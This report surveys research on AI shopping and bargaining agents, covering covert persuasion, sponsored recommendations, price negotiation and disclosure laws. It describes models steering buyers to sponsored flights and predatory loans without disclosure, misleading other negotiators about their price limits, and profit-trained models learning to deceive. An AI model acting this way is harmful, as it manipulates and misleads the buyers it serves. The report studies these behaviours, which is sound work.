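The AI models' advantage came from how much they wrote. In the first experiment, they replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than the debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

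By contrast, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that covert persuasion barely worked in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

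The covert chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and 40% of users never saw it come up. Users who heard the arguments more often weren't more persuaded, which suggests that brief remarks have little effect even when repeated. The persuasion also made people in this group slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

Most differences between shopping and politics favor the persuader. Someone who asks for a product gives the agent an opening to persuade them, so the scarcity of openings that protected users in Velez and colleagues' study largely disappears. In the bookshop study, the share of readers swayed in a single session was 14 percentage points higher with an assistant that hid its aims than with a neutral one. The weak political result is a better guide to what happens when a general chatbot slips a brand name into an unrelated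 conversation.

Persuasion doesn't have to last as long in sales as in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a serious problem for a political campaign that starts early. A seller only needs the buyer to stay convinced until she has paid, or at most until she can no longer return the product.

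A shopping assistant also decides which alternatives people see and how it describes them, whereas a debater can't stop anyone from looking up the other side. Fear of losing customers probably restrains a shop more than fear of losing supporters restrains a political campaign, but only to the extent that customers notice the steering.

One AI agent raised donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but this doesn't show that AI agents would outsell shop staff by the same margin. The donors were giving away pennies they had just received, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced salespeople, who they note might do better. In shops, AI agents have so far roughly matched ordinary staff. Similarly, Su and colleagues found that the strongest models sold to simulated customers in Chinese about as well as salespeople of junior to intermediate skill.

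### When steering harms a buyer

Suppose a buyer would have chosen product A, and an agent moves her to product B. Let *v* be what each product would be worth to her if she knew the facts, and *p* its price. Her loss is then

(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) − (*v*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

A shopper's loss can be negative, which means the agent helped her. The average loss per shopper is the share of shoppers the agent moves, multiplied by the average loss among them. If the third of readers who switched books each lost 50 cents' worth of enjoyment, the average loss was 17 cents. If an agent moved the same share of shoppers to a washing machine that cost $150 more and washed no better, the average loss would be about $51. People probably check more carefully before buying a washing machine, so the agent might well move a smaller share of them, but even with a tenth of that share,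 the average loss would be far larger than in the bookshop.

Random sponsorship also makes the bookshop a mild case. Real sponsors pay for promotion, and the sellers who can pay the most are often those with the highest profit margins. Buyers may then get less for their money. Over time, sellers might also spend money on sponsorship instead of on improving their products. An experiment on individual shoppers can't detect that harm.

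Some people would say that the readers were wronged even if they lost nothing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, where someone undermines a person's ability to reason, from harm in the outcome. On this view, an assistant that invents doubts about four books wrongs the reader even if she loves the fifth. Shop assistants have always praised whatever earns them a commission, and customers expect it, but most of the readers apparently took their AI assistant for an impartial guide. The argument that they were wronged is therefore much weaker for an agent on a shop's own website than for one that people consult as an adviser.

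*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which an assistant ranks products correctly and some buyers still end up worse off. For instance, the best mattress might cost more than two others, one nearly as good and one clearly worse. Next to the worse mattress, the best one looks worth the extra money. If the assistant shows it beside the nearly-as-good one instead, the extra money seems to buy very little, and some buyers switch even though the best mattress would have suited them better. Other buyers in the model gain from lower prices. Measuring harm therefore requires looking at what buyers end up with, not only at whether the assistant's ranking was fair.

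### Flights, loans and supplements

Several researchers have studied higher-stakes purchases, though none has watched people spend large sums of their own money. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to help simulated travelers book a flight. The models' instructions suggested favoring certain airlines, whose tickets cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. When the traveler could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

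In another test, users with money troubles asked for help, and the sponsor was a predatory lender. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender's loan 71% of the time.

As in the bookshop, the models rarely needed to lie. When they promoted a sponsored flight to someone who had asked for a different one, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers. But the models often didn't disclose that the flight was sponsored. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight in many cases, although it often increased them for GPT-5.1.

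*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats these tests on twelve models. Asking for a comparison table, in about thirty tokens, removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. This didn't solve the problem of harmful products such as the loans, because a comparison table is of little use to someone whose best option is not to borrow.

These tests show what models recommend but not whether people would follow the advice. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro in experiments on 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, and the model secretly argued for one option. A comparison group read cards that also favored one option.

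In the investment task, the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to put a small bonus into their chosen strategy. Instructing it to use manipulative tactics made little difference to either result. In the supplement task, the model changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate, and it didn't get significantly more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. An agent's success at selling books or funds may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would sell medicine.

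Researchers can't ethically push people into real losses, so the funds and supplements were fictional and the bonuses were small. This limits what such experiments can show about harm.

### Measuring real losses

Researchers could avoid the ethical problem by using products that are identical except for their price. Two index funds can hold the same shares but charge different fees, and two websites can sell the same seat on a flight at different prices. A participant whom the agent steers to the more expensive option loses the difference, whatever her tastes, and the researchers can refund it afterwards. For insurance, where the right choice depends on the person, independent experts could work out each participant's best plan before she talks to the agent.

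Such a test would need a group with a neutral assistant, to show what people would have bought without steering. It should also include people who would be better off buying nothing, and count how many of them buy. Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their assistants to persuade, so another group should get the milder instructions a shop might use. The researchers should report losses separately for people who know little about the product, because an average can hide large losses among a few people.

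Participants should spend money they already had, because people spend a bonus they received ten minutes ago more freely. After each buyer has used her purchase for a few months, the researchers should show her a neutral description of what she turned down and offer a free exchange. A buyer who still keeps her choice gives much better evidence that the agent did her no harm than a reader who turns down a dollar.

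## Whether AI bargainers profit from private information

A shop whose AI agent can haggle has another way to use information about a buyer. In simulations, ordinary language models have been surprisingly bad at this. They mislead the other side about their own limits, but in the most direct test they got worse deals when they were given the other side's limit than when they had to estimate it. A small model trained to maximize profit bargained much harder and less honestly. Few of these experiments involved human buyers.

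### Splitting a dollar

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) introduces its experiments with the example of a shopper who could buy a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a vendor who could sell it elsewhere for $1.00. These limits are their reservation prices, and a deal at any price in between would give them $1.00 to share. If both people know both limits, an obvious price is $1.50. It is also the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, because it maximizes the product of the two gains, (2.00 − *p*) × (*p* − 1.00), where *p* is the price. The product is 0.25 at $1.50 but only 0.16 at $1.80.

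Private information should upset this balance. If the vendor knows that the shopper would pay $2.00 but she doesn't know his limit, he can ask for $1.95 and say he paid $1.90 for the rice. She can't check this, and $1.95 is still below her limit. If she replies that she can't go above $1.40, he knows she is bluffing. William Samuelson in 1984, and Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry in 1986, predicted that the better-informed side would take most of the gain, either with a take-it-or-leave-it offer or by holding out.

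When neither side knows the other's limit, both have a reason to bluff, and some mutually beneficial deals fall through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can prevent every such failure.

### Informed sellers who earned less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had language models bargain over rice, bananas, soap and seven other cheap goods. In each round, the buyer and the seller each submitted a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

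The researchers drew new price limits for every trial, always leaving room for a deal, and varied which agents knew the other side's limit. An agent that didn't know that limit still knew the range it was drawn from. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00.

Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself, with 80 trials in each condition. The table shows the seller's average share of the gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

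| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 64% | 43% |

Sellers that knew more than the buyer got only 28 to 42% of the gain. With $1.00 to share, that means a price of about $1.28 to $1.42. Informed buyers did just as badly. The cleanest comparison is between the first two columns, because the buyer is equally uninformed in both. Telling the seller the buyer's limit lowered the seller's share by 15 to 19 percentage points.

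The informed agents tended to mislead the other side about their own limits, so they didn't lose out by being honest. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully they spoke about those limits on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means complete openness. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

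These scores are rough. A second AI judge found more outright lies, and one of the researchers, who checked 20 negotiations by hand, was stricter than any of the AI judges. But the prices don't depend on a judge, and they show the same reversal in all five models.

### Bold and timid offers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace the reversal mainly to opening offers. Uninformed agents typically opened about a fifth of the way into the range of the other side's possible limits, measured from the end that favored them. A rice buyer would open at about $1.38, which was usually too low to accept because the seller's limit could be anywhere up to $2.10. About two-thirds of uninformed buyers' opening offers, and slightly more of uninformed sellers', were beyond the other side's true limit, compared with only 5 to 7% of opening offers when both sides knew everything. The uninformed agents then conceded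 more, but they still came out ahead because they had started so far away.

Agents that knew the other side's limit seem to have treated it as a boundary for their own offers. A person who knows that a vendor can't go below $1.65 might still open at $1.00, but the models rarely made such offers. Informed agents also conceded more when their opponent was uninformed. With $1.00 to share, an informed seller's last offer was 13 cents lower than when the buyer was fully informed too. The researchers suggest that models that know a deal is possible settle for one instead of trying to get better terms.

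The prices that agents offered mattered more than what they said. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange only prices, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs.

However, the design may make uninformed buyers look better at bargaining than they would be in real purchases. They knew the range of the seller's possible limits, so they could open with an ambitious offer. A driver who gets a $480 quote for brakes doesn't know whether the garage would accept $350 or $450, so she might open at $460 and think that was low. The predictions from the 1980s also come from somewhat different bargaining games, and Qwen3-8B, a smaller and older model, didn't show the reversal.

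*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in a more complicated negotiation. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, color, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal for that side).

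Giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the list clearly didn't help the seller. The share of negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to 22%. Giving the list only to the buyer had almost no effect.

The seller's written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly from the list, but the seller then gave her what she wanted without asking for much in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers that had won on those points. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about money. Requiring both agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

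An earlier test, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), also found that models stay close to their opening prices. One model reached the same median price, $232,500, whether the seller had good alternatives and plenty of time or poor alternatives and little time.

This suggests that a shop could gain more from teaching its agent to open high and concede slowly than from giving it more data about customers. Lei's simple pricing rule for Mercedes extras beat the language models by opening high and conceding slowly.

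### A test that favored sellers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, appear to find the opposite. They had 13 models bargain over a price, 1,800 times each, and 12 of them got a larger share of the gain as sellers than as buyers. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the test. The median difference was about 4 percentage points, and the largest was 14, for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. For example, GLM-5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90% as a seller.

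This doesn't contradict the grocery results, because the sellers had no advantage in information. In both roles, the model knew only its own limit, as in the first column of the table above. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the sellers' edge. Models may have learned more firmly that sellers ask high prices than that buyers offer low ones. Or the range of prices the test allowed may have left sellers more room to open high. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

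Another of their experiments does test the value of information, and its result is less comforting for buyers. The researchers told some models the opponent's true limit, how urgently it needed a deal and how tough it was. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, this closed essentially the whole gap between their usual profits and those of a strategy the researchers had calculated in advance. GPT-4o-mini barely benefited. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 accurate probabilities instead of the facts closed only about 1% of the gap. (Zhang and colleagues also report that leading models closed only a limited part of the gap in another test that revealed hidden information, so the benefit may be less reliable than this suggests.)

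The difference in opponents probably explains why the facts helped here and hurt in the grocery experiment. Zhang and colleagues used a computer program with fixed rules, and each of its counteroffers moved from its previous price toward its limit. A model that knows the limit can wait for the program to get close. In the grocery experiment, the opponent was another language model, which opened aggressively and stopped well short of its limit. Human buyers could resemble either opponent. Someone who has no idea what a repair should cost and gives way a little each time the shop refuses would be a lot like the program.

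Even when one side has private information, other factors can affect the outcome more. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Most of the variation that the experiment's design produced came from how patient each side was instructed to be, a setting that a company can change quickly and without learning anything about its customers.

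### People bargaining with AI

The clothing retailer ASOS has used a bargaining bot called Nibble, and Walmart negotiates with some of its suppliers through chatbots. Researchers have only begun to study how people respond to these bots.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka, mostly students, bargain for real money in March 2026. Two players had to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second refused it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first refused that, the first made a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the points by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second. Some participants played against one another and others against GPT-5.4.

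People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. GPT-5.4 was more predictable, opening with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 games, although a second player who cared only about money would have accepted 16. Participants accepted about 86% of its offers below an even split and about 85% of such offers from people, so they didn't seem to resent a lopsided offer more when it came from a machine.

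In a third group, participants had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI agent had earned from someone else instead of their own earnings. The AI's points could therefore go to another participant, and people accepted 97.6% of its uneven offers. Fu and colleagues attribute the increase to concern for that other person, but participants had to work out for themselves that someone else could receive the AI's points. If the explanation is right, a repair shop's agent might get higher prices by mentioning that it works for a small family business.

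All players knew how much there was to divide, so the experiment did not test the effect of private information. It does show that GPT-5.4 took less than it could have when its instructions only explained the game.

Fu and colleagues summarize two other experiments that more closely resemble shopping. Shen and Jin (2024) asked people to imagine consumer negotiations and found that they adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they assumed its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. An AI seller might therefore profit from *appearing* better informed, even if it uses its information poorly.

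In Chen and Huang (2026), people playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, not talk freely. Conversation may protect buyers as well as expose them, since it gives them a chance to object.

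### Training a model on profit

The models in these experiments had been trained to be helpful assistants, but not to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model to bargain. They had Qwen3-8B negotiate repeatedly and rewarded it with its share of the gain, or nothing if there was no deal. They trained buyers and sellers separately, with two training methods, and compared each trained model with the original on the same trials.

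The trained sellers bargained much harder. When the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, one training method raised the average price in completed deals by 35 cents for every dollar of possible gain, and the other raised it by 47 cents. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers who made a deal lost money on average. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, by 13 and 28 percentage points respectively.

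The two trained sellers also became less honest, scoring 0.44 and 0.72 points below the untrained model's average of about 2 on the four-point scale. The reward contained nothing about lying, so the models learned to mislead only because doing so earned them more. The effects on price and honesty also appeared with goods worth up to $10,000, although the training had used only cheap ones.

The trained seller's friendly messages seem to have made its prices easier to accept. In a test where the buyer knew more than the seller, removing the messages cut the harsher seller's deal rate from 63% to 2.5%. The few buyers who still bought paid high prices.

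Training had a similar effect on buyers. Trained buyers that knew the seller's limit lowered the average price by about 45 cents per dollar of possible gain, and their honesty scores fell by 0.35. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals in most conditions, and the two sides' combined earnings fell.

These results come from a small model, trained with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, bargaining against an equally weak opponent. Better models rarely make the mistake of paying more than their limit. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted money-losing contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. A trained seller might therefore gain much less from a competent buyer. But the fall in honesty, which both AI judges found, doesn't depend on such mistakes.

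*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is a better-known warning about training models to sell, but its evidence on sales is weaker. El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers compared two pitches for the same product, and the model learned from the pitch most of them preferred. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

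The 6.3% sales gain and the 14% increase in misrepresentation come from different training methods, both applied to Meta's Llama model. The first method increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the second raised sales by 5.9%. The 14% increase was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across the 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. Alibaba's Qwen model became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so deception evidently didn't sell the products.

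In 925 comparisons, human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time. A more appealing pitch isn't necessarily less honest, and the researchers' check detected no misrepresentation in about 97% of the trained model's pitches.

Training an agent on sales therefore doesn't have to teach it to lie. Much depends on what else the training rewards. Tannenbaum's Javo, which also learned from examples of claims and discounts to avoid, rarely used pressure tactics. A shop that rewards its agent only for profit takes a larger risk, because a false statement about costs can increase profit in almost any negotiation.

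### Putting a person on the other side

A general assistant told to sell may mislead buyers but bargain too cautiously to profit from it. Training on profit can make the same kind of model bargain more boldly. Buyers have most reason to fear a seller that is bold, misleading and well informed, but no one has yet tested such a seller on people who spend their own money.

In an experiment, researchers can set the most a buyer would pay, which they can't see in a real shop. They could promise to buy an item back from each participant for $20, so that no sensible participant would pay more than $20 for it. If the item costs the seller $10, the two sides have $10 to share. Half of the participants would bargain with a general assistant told to make as much money as possible, and the other half with the same model after it had been trained for profit. In each group, the agent would see the $20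 limit in a randomly chosen half of the negotiations.

If the general assistant earned less when it saw the limit, as in the grocery simulations, a shop would gain little by giving it data about customers' budgets. If the trained agent earned $8 when it saw the limit and $5 when it didn't, knowing the limit would be worth $3 a sale, and buyers would have good reason to hide their budgets. The researchers could compare the agent's statements about its costs with the true figure and see whether false claims led to higher prices. If buyers' shares varied by about 25 percentage points around the average, roughly 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

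Some participants should also learn the range of the seller's possible costs, as the simulated buyers did. If knowing that range made the simulated buyers bold, publishing what common repairs cost garages might help drivers more than teaching them not to reveal their budgets.

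## Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule requires a seller to tell buyers something it might prefer to leave out. Lawmakers have mostly chosen facts that fit on a label: that the agent is an AI, that a product is sponsored, or that a price uses personal data. There is little evidence that these labels protect buyers. The most promising results come from disclosing what the seller has told its agent to maximize, which the law barely addresses.

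### Why lawmakers start with disclosure

A ban on personal prices would stop the headphone shop from charging Ana $90, but it would also stop the shop from selling to Cara at $38. A notice leaves both free to accept or refuse the offer, and the shop only has to add a line of text. A regulator can also require the notice without knowing what headphones should cost or who should get a discount.

Disclosure can even protect people who never read it. If a garage has to reveal that its agent earns a commission on brake discs, and one driver in five goes elsewhere as a result, the garage may drop the commission. The other four drivers then benefit too.

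In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that competition might lead sellers to disclose what they know without any law. Suppose garages know how honest their agents are and can prove it. The most honest garage publishes its proof. Drivers then think less of the garages that have stayed silent, so the next most honest garage publishes too, and this continues until only the worst garage hasn't published.

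The argument fails if garages can't prove their honesty or if drivers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the second condition in a laboratory game and found that people were too trusting when the other side withheld information. This finding is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

### That the seller is an AI

In 2019, Xueming Luo and three colleagues published the best-known experiment on this kind of disclosure. A financial company in Asia phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan, using human employees for some calls and a voice chatbot for others. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told this were curt with the chatbot and thought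 it less knowledgeable and less caring.

Openly labeled agents seem to do much better in 2026. In a trial on 20 websites, Javo, whose greeting identifies it as an AI, did as well as employees among people who used the chat.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the customers were in different situations. Luo and colleagues' customers answered an unsolicited phone call, and it is easy to hang up on a machine. Javo's customers had chosen to type a question on a shop's website. Luo and colleagues also found that the label did less damage among customers with more experience of AI, and by 2026 most people have some.

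Tannenbaum's trial had no unlabeled version of Javo, however, so it can't rule out that the label reduced sales. Visitors who dislike talking to machines may not have written to it. The safest conclusion is that the 79.7% figure applies to one kind of sale at one time, and that the sales lost to disclosure now are unknown but probably much smaller for a shop's own chat.

It is also unclear whether the customers who turned down the loan were better off. Learning that the caller is a chatbot gives a customer no information about the interest rate. These customers may have avoided an unsuitable loan, or they may have missed a suitable one because of a prejudice about machines.

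The laws on this point vary in how much they demand:

- **California.** Since July 2019, a company may not use an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. A clear label is a complete defense.
- **Utah.** Under a 2024 law that the state narrowed in 2025, most businesses have to admit that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks.
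- **Maine.** Since September 2025, a business has had to tell customers about a chatbot that could lead a reasonable person to think it was human.
- **European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act has applied to AI systems that talk to people since August 2, 2026. Their makers must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The European rule is the strictest about timing, because people must get the information no later than the first interaction. The timing matters because Luo and colleagues found that sellers lost fewer sales when they disclosed later. A seller that could choose when to disclose would wait until the customer liked the agent.

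Knowing that an expert is an AI can help a buyer when the AI is less honest than a person. In Erlei's markets with no rules, fewer buyers went to Claude than to human experts, and those who stayed away avoided a loss. But people who know they are talking to a machine may still not know whom it works for. Every reader who used the chat in the e-book experiment knew it was a chatbot, and it still persuaded about a third of them to choose a different book.

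### That a product is sponsored

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated advertisements disguised as ordinary content as deceptive, and in 2015 it explained how that principle applies online. Since May 2022, the European Union has required companies that show search results to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. An AI assistant that recommends sponsored books in conversation raises the same concern, and the obvious answer is to label those recommendations as sponsored.

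In one version of their bookshop, Salvi and colleagues warned readers at the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books throughout the session. With the warning and labels, 55.5% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade them without disclosure. The difference was not statistically significant.

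Labels may still have a modest effect, which an experiment with about 400 readers in each version could miss. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the label's effect between a 12-point fall and a 1-point rise. The two groups were also recruited a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less clean. But persuasion had added 34 points to begin with, so even a 12-point fall would leave nearly two-thirds of that effect, and the best estimate leaves more than four-fifths.

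The labels did make readers somewhat more suspicious. The average detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still strangely low for labeled books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers noticed the labels without connecting them to the assistant's advice. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of readers keeping their book fell by 5 percentage points, as it did among readers who had seen no labels. Readers apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

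A likely reason is that the label was attached to the wrong part of the conversation. The assistant's doubts about the other four books predicted readers' choices better than its praise for the sponsored one. A label beside the sponsored book warns readers to discount the praise but not the doubts, and it may even make the assistant's remarks about the unlabeled books look impartial.

The assistants also worked around the label by sometimes presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. Otherwise, they used almost the same tactics as before. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient, and suggest that regulators also look at how companies instruct their agents.

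### That a price uses personal data

New York has the most direct law on personalized prices. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In on Dynamic and Algorithmic Pricing*. A company that uses an algorithm and personal data to set a price must show this sentence with the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* explains that personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or device. The state's attorney general has written to Instacart to ask whether it complies.

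The European Union has required a similar notice for most online sales since May 2022. A seller must tell the buyer if it used automated decision-making to personalize the price, but it doesn't have to reveal which data it used.

Under either notice, Ana and Cara would see the same sentence, although Ana is paying extra and Cara is getting a discount. The notice could put Cara off a good deal, and it wouldn't help Ana if she took it to mean that she was getting a special offer.

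The National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association, challenged the New York law in court, arguing that it forced companies to speak against their will, in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge dismissed the case on October 8, 2025 (Berg, 2025, *Retailers Lose Bid To Ax NY Algorithmic Pricing Law*), and the retailers appealed. In *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that supports the retailers, complains of a "large and ominous disclaimer" and says that New York never showed that such prices harm the public. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, filed a brief supporting the state.

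The complaint about tone has some merit, since the sentence sounds like a warning even when it appears next to a discount. But the statement is true, and US courts generally give governments more room to require plain factual statements than to restrict what companies say.

A recent ruling could make that difference more important. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a state law against landlords' use of certain rent-setting software. She treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, though she called the decision a "close call". Devlin (2026) thinks, in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, that laws restricting such recommendations are now the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that several states and cities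 have banned some personalized pricing. If courts strike down those bans, states and cities may be left with notice requirements.

#### The FTC's proposal

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a national policy on personalized pricing that would require more disclosure than New York's sentence. A company would have to disclose clearly that it has personalized a price, the basis for doing so, and the types of data it used, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. The duty would apply where shoppers reasonably expect that a price doesn't depend on their personal data, as Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026) explains.

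The FTC says Congress hasn't given it the power to prohibit personalized prices in all circumstances. It can, however, enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that people who see a listed price assume everyone else sees the same one, so a company that lets them go on believing this while adjusting the price to each person may be deceiving them.

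Willkie (2026) lists some of the cases the FTC has in mind. A food delivery company charges more because its data suggest a customer can't easily leave home. A hotel raises the rate for someone traveling to a funeral. A rideshare company charges more when a customer has no competing app on her phone. A sales agent wouldn't need to buy data to do any of this, because customers mention funerals and broken-down cars in conversation.

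The FTC took comments on the proposal until September 25 and had not adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would only state how the agency interprets existing law, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken that law.

The FTC is studying how common personalized pricing is. As part of the study, it ordered nine companies on October 28, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. They have 45 days to answer (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The orders don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

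#### How shoppers respond

There is little evidence on whether such notices change what people do. In a laboratory test the OECD published in 2021, with participants in Ireland and Chile, the notices did little to help people recognize personalized prices and had no clear effect on what they bought. Participants were spending research money in a simulated shop, so the result is far from final, but it does not support the idea that a sentence beside the price is enough.

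In *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, customers could see what someone else paid, and they responded to it. According to MediaPost's *State AGs Cracking Down On Customized Pricing*, a group of state attorneys general has asked the FTC for similar disclosure. They want food delivery services to disclose how a customer's price differs from the one the general public sees.

That would help Ana, who would learn that she is paying $20 extra, and reassure Cara. But a shop could get around the rule by raising the public price to $110, which nobody would pay, and presenting all three personal prices as discounts. A better comparison would be the average price customers paid over the past month, which is harder to fake.

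The FTC's more detailed notice might also work by embarrassing sellers. A hotel would be much less willing to tell a guest that her room costs more because she is going to a funeral than to show her a vague sentence about algorithms. If companies use personalized prices less often because they don't want to explain them, the notice will have worked even though few shoppers read it.

### What the agent is trying to maximize

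Erlei tested disclosing the agent's instructions, which are closer to the source of the problem. In his earlier markets, one sentence of instructions could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as an honest expert instead of cheating, but buyers stayed away because they couldn't see that sentence. In a further experiment, he showed it to some buyers.

Human sellers could set prices and choose treatments themselves or hand both jobs to Claude, and most handed them over. In some markets, Claude always worked to maximize the seller's own payoff. In others, each seller who used Claude picked one of four objectives for it. The most popular were maximizing the seller's payoff and maximizing the total payoff of both players, while about a fifth chose fairness between seller and buyer.

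Then 610 human buyers saw the prices and learned which sellers had used Claude, but only some also saw Claude's objective. The table gives the results for markets with no other rules. As in the earlier markets, a buyer and a seller could share up to 6 points on average, and a buyer who stayed out kept 1.6.

| Claude's objective | Buyers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Points per buyer | Points per seller |
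|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller, shown to buyers | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, shown to buyers | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Letting sellers choose a kinder objective had almost no effect when buyers couldn't see it. When buyers could see it, the gains from trade rose by about 40%, and most of the increase went to buyers.

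When objectives were hidden, 53% of buyers chose a selfish version of Claude and 20% chose one that maximized the total payoff. When buyers could see the objectives, those shares were 11% and 58%. The selfish version drew more buyers when objectives were hidden because it looked cheaper. It charged 3 points for the small treatment and 5 for the big one, while the version that maximized the total payoff charged 4 and 8. But the selfish version gave everyone the small treatment and charged 5 for it, which left the average buyer with no gain. The other version solved every problem, so even a buyer who paid 8 came out 2 points ahead.

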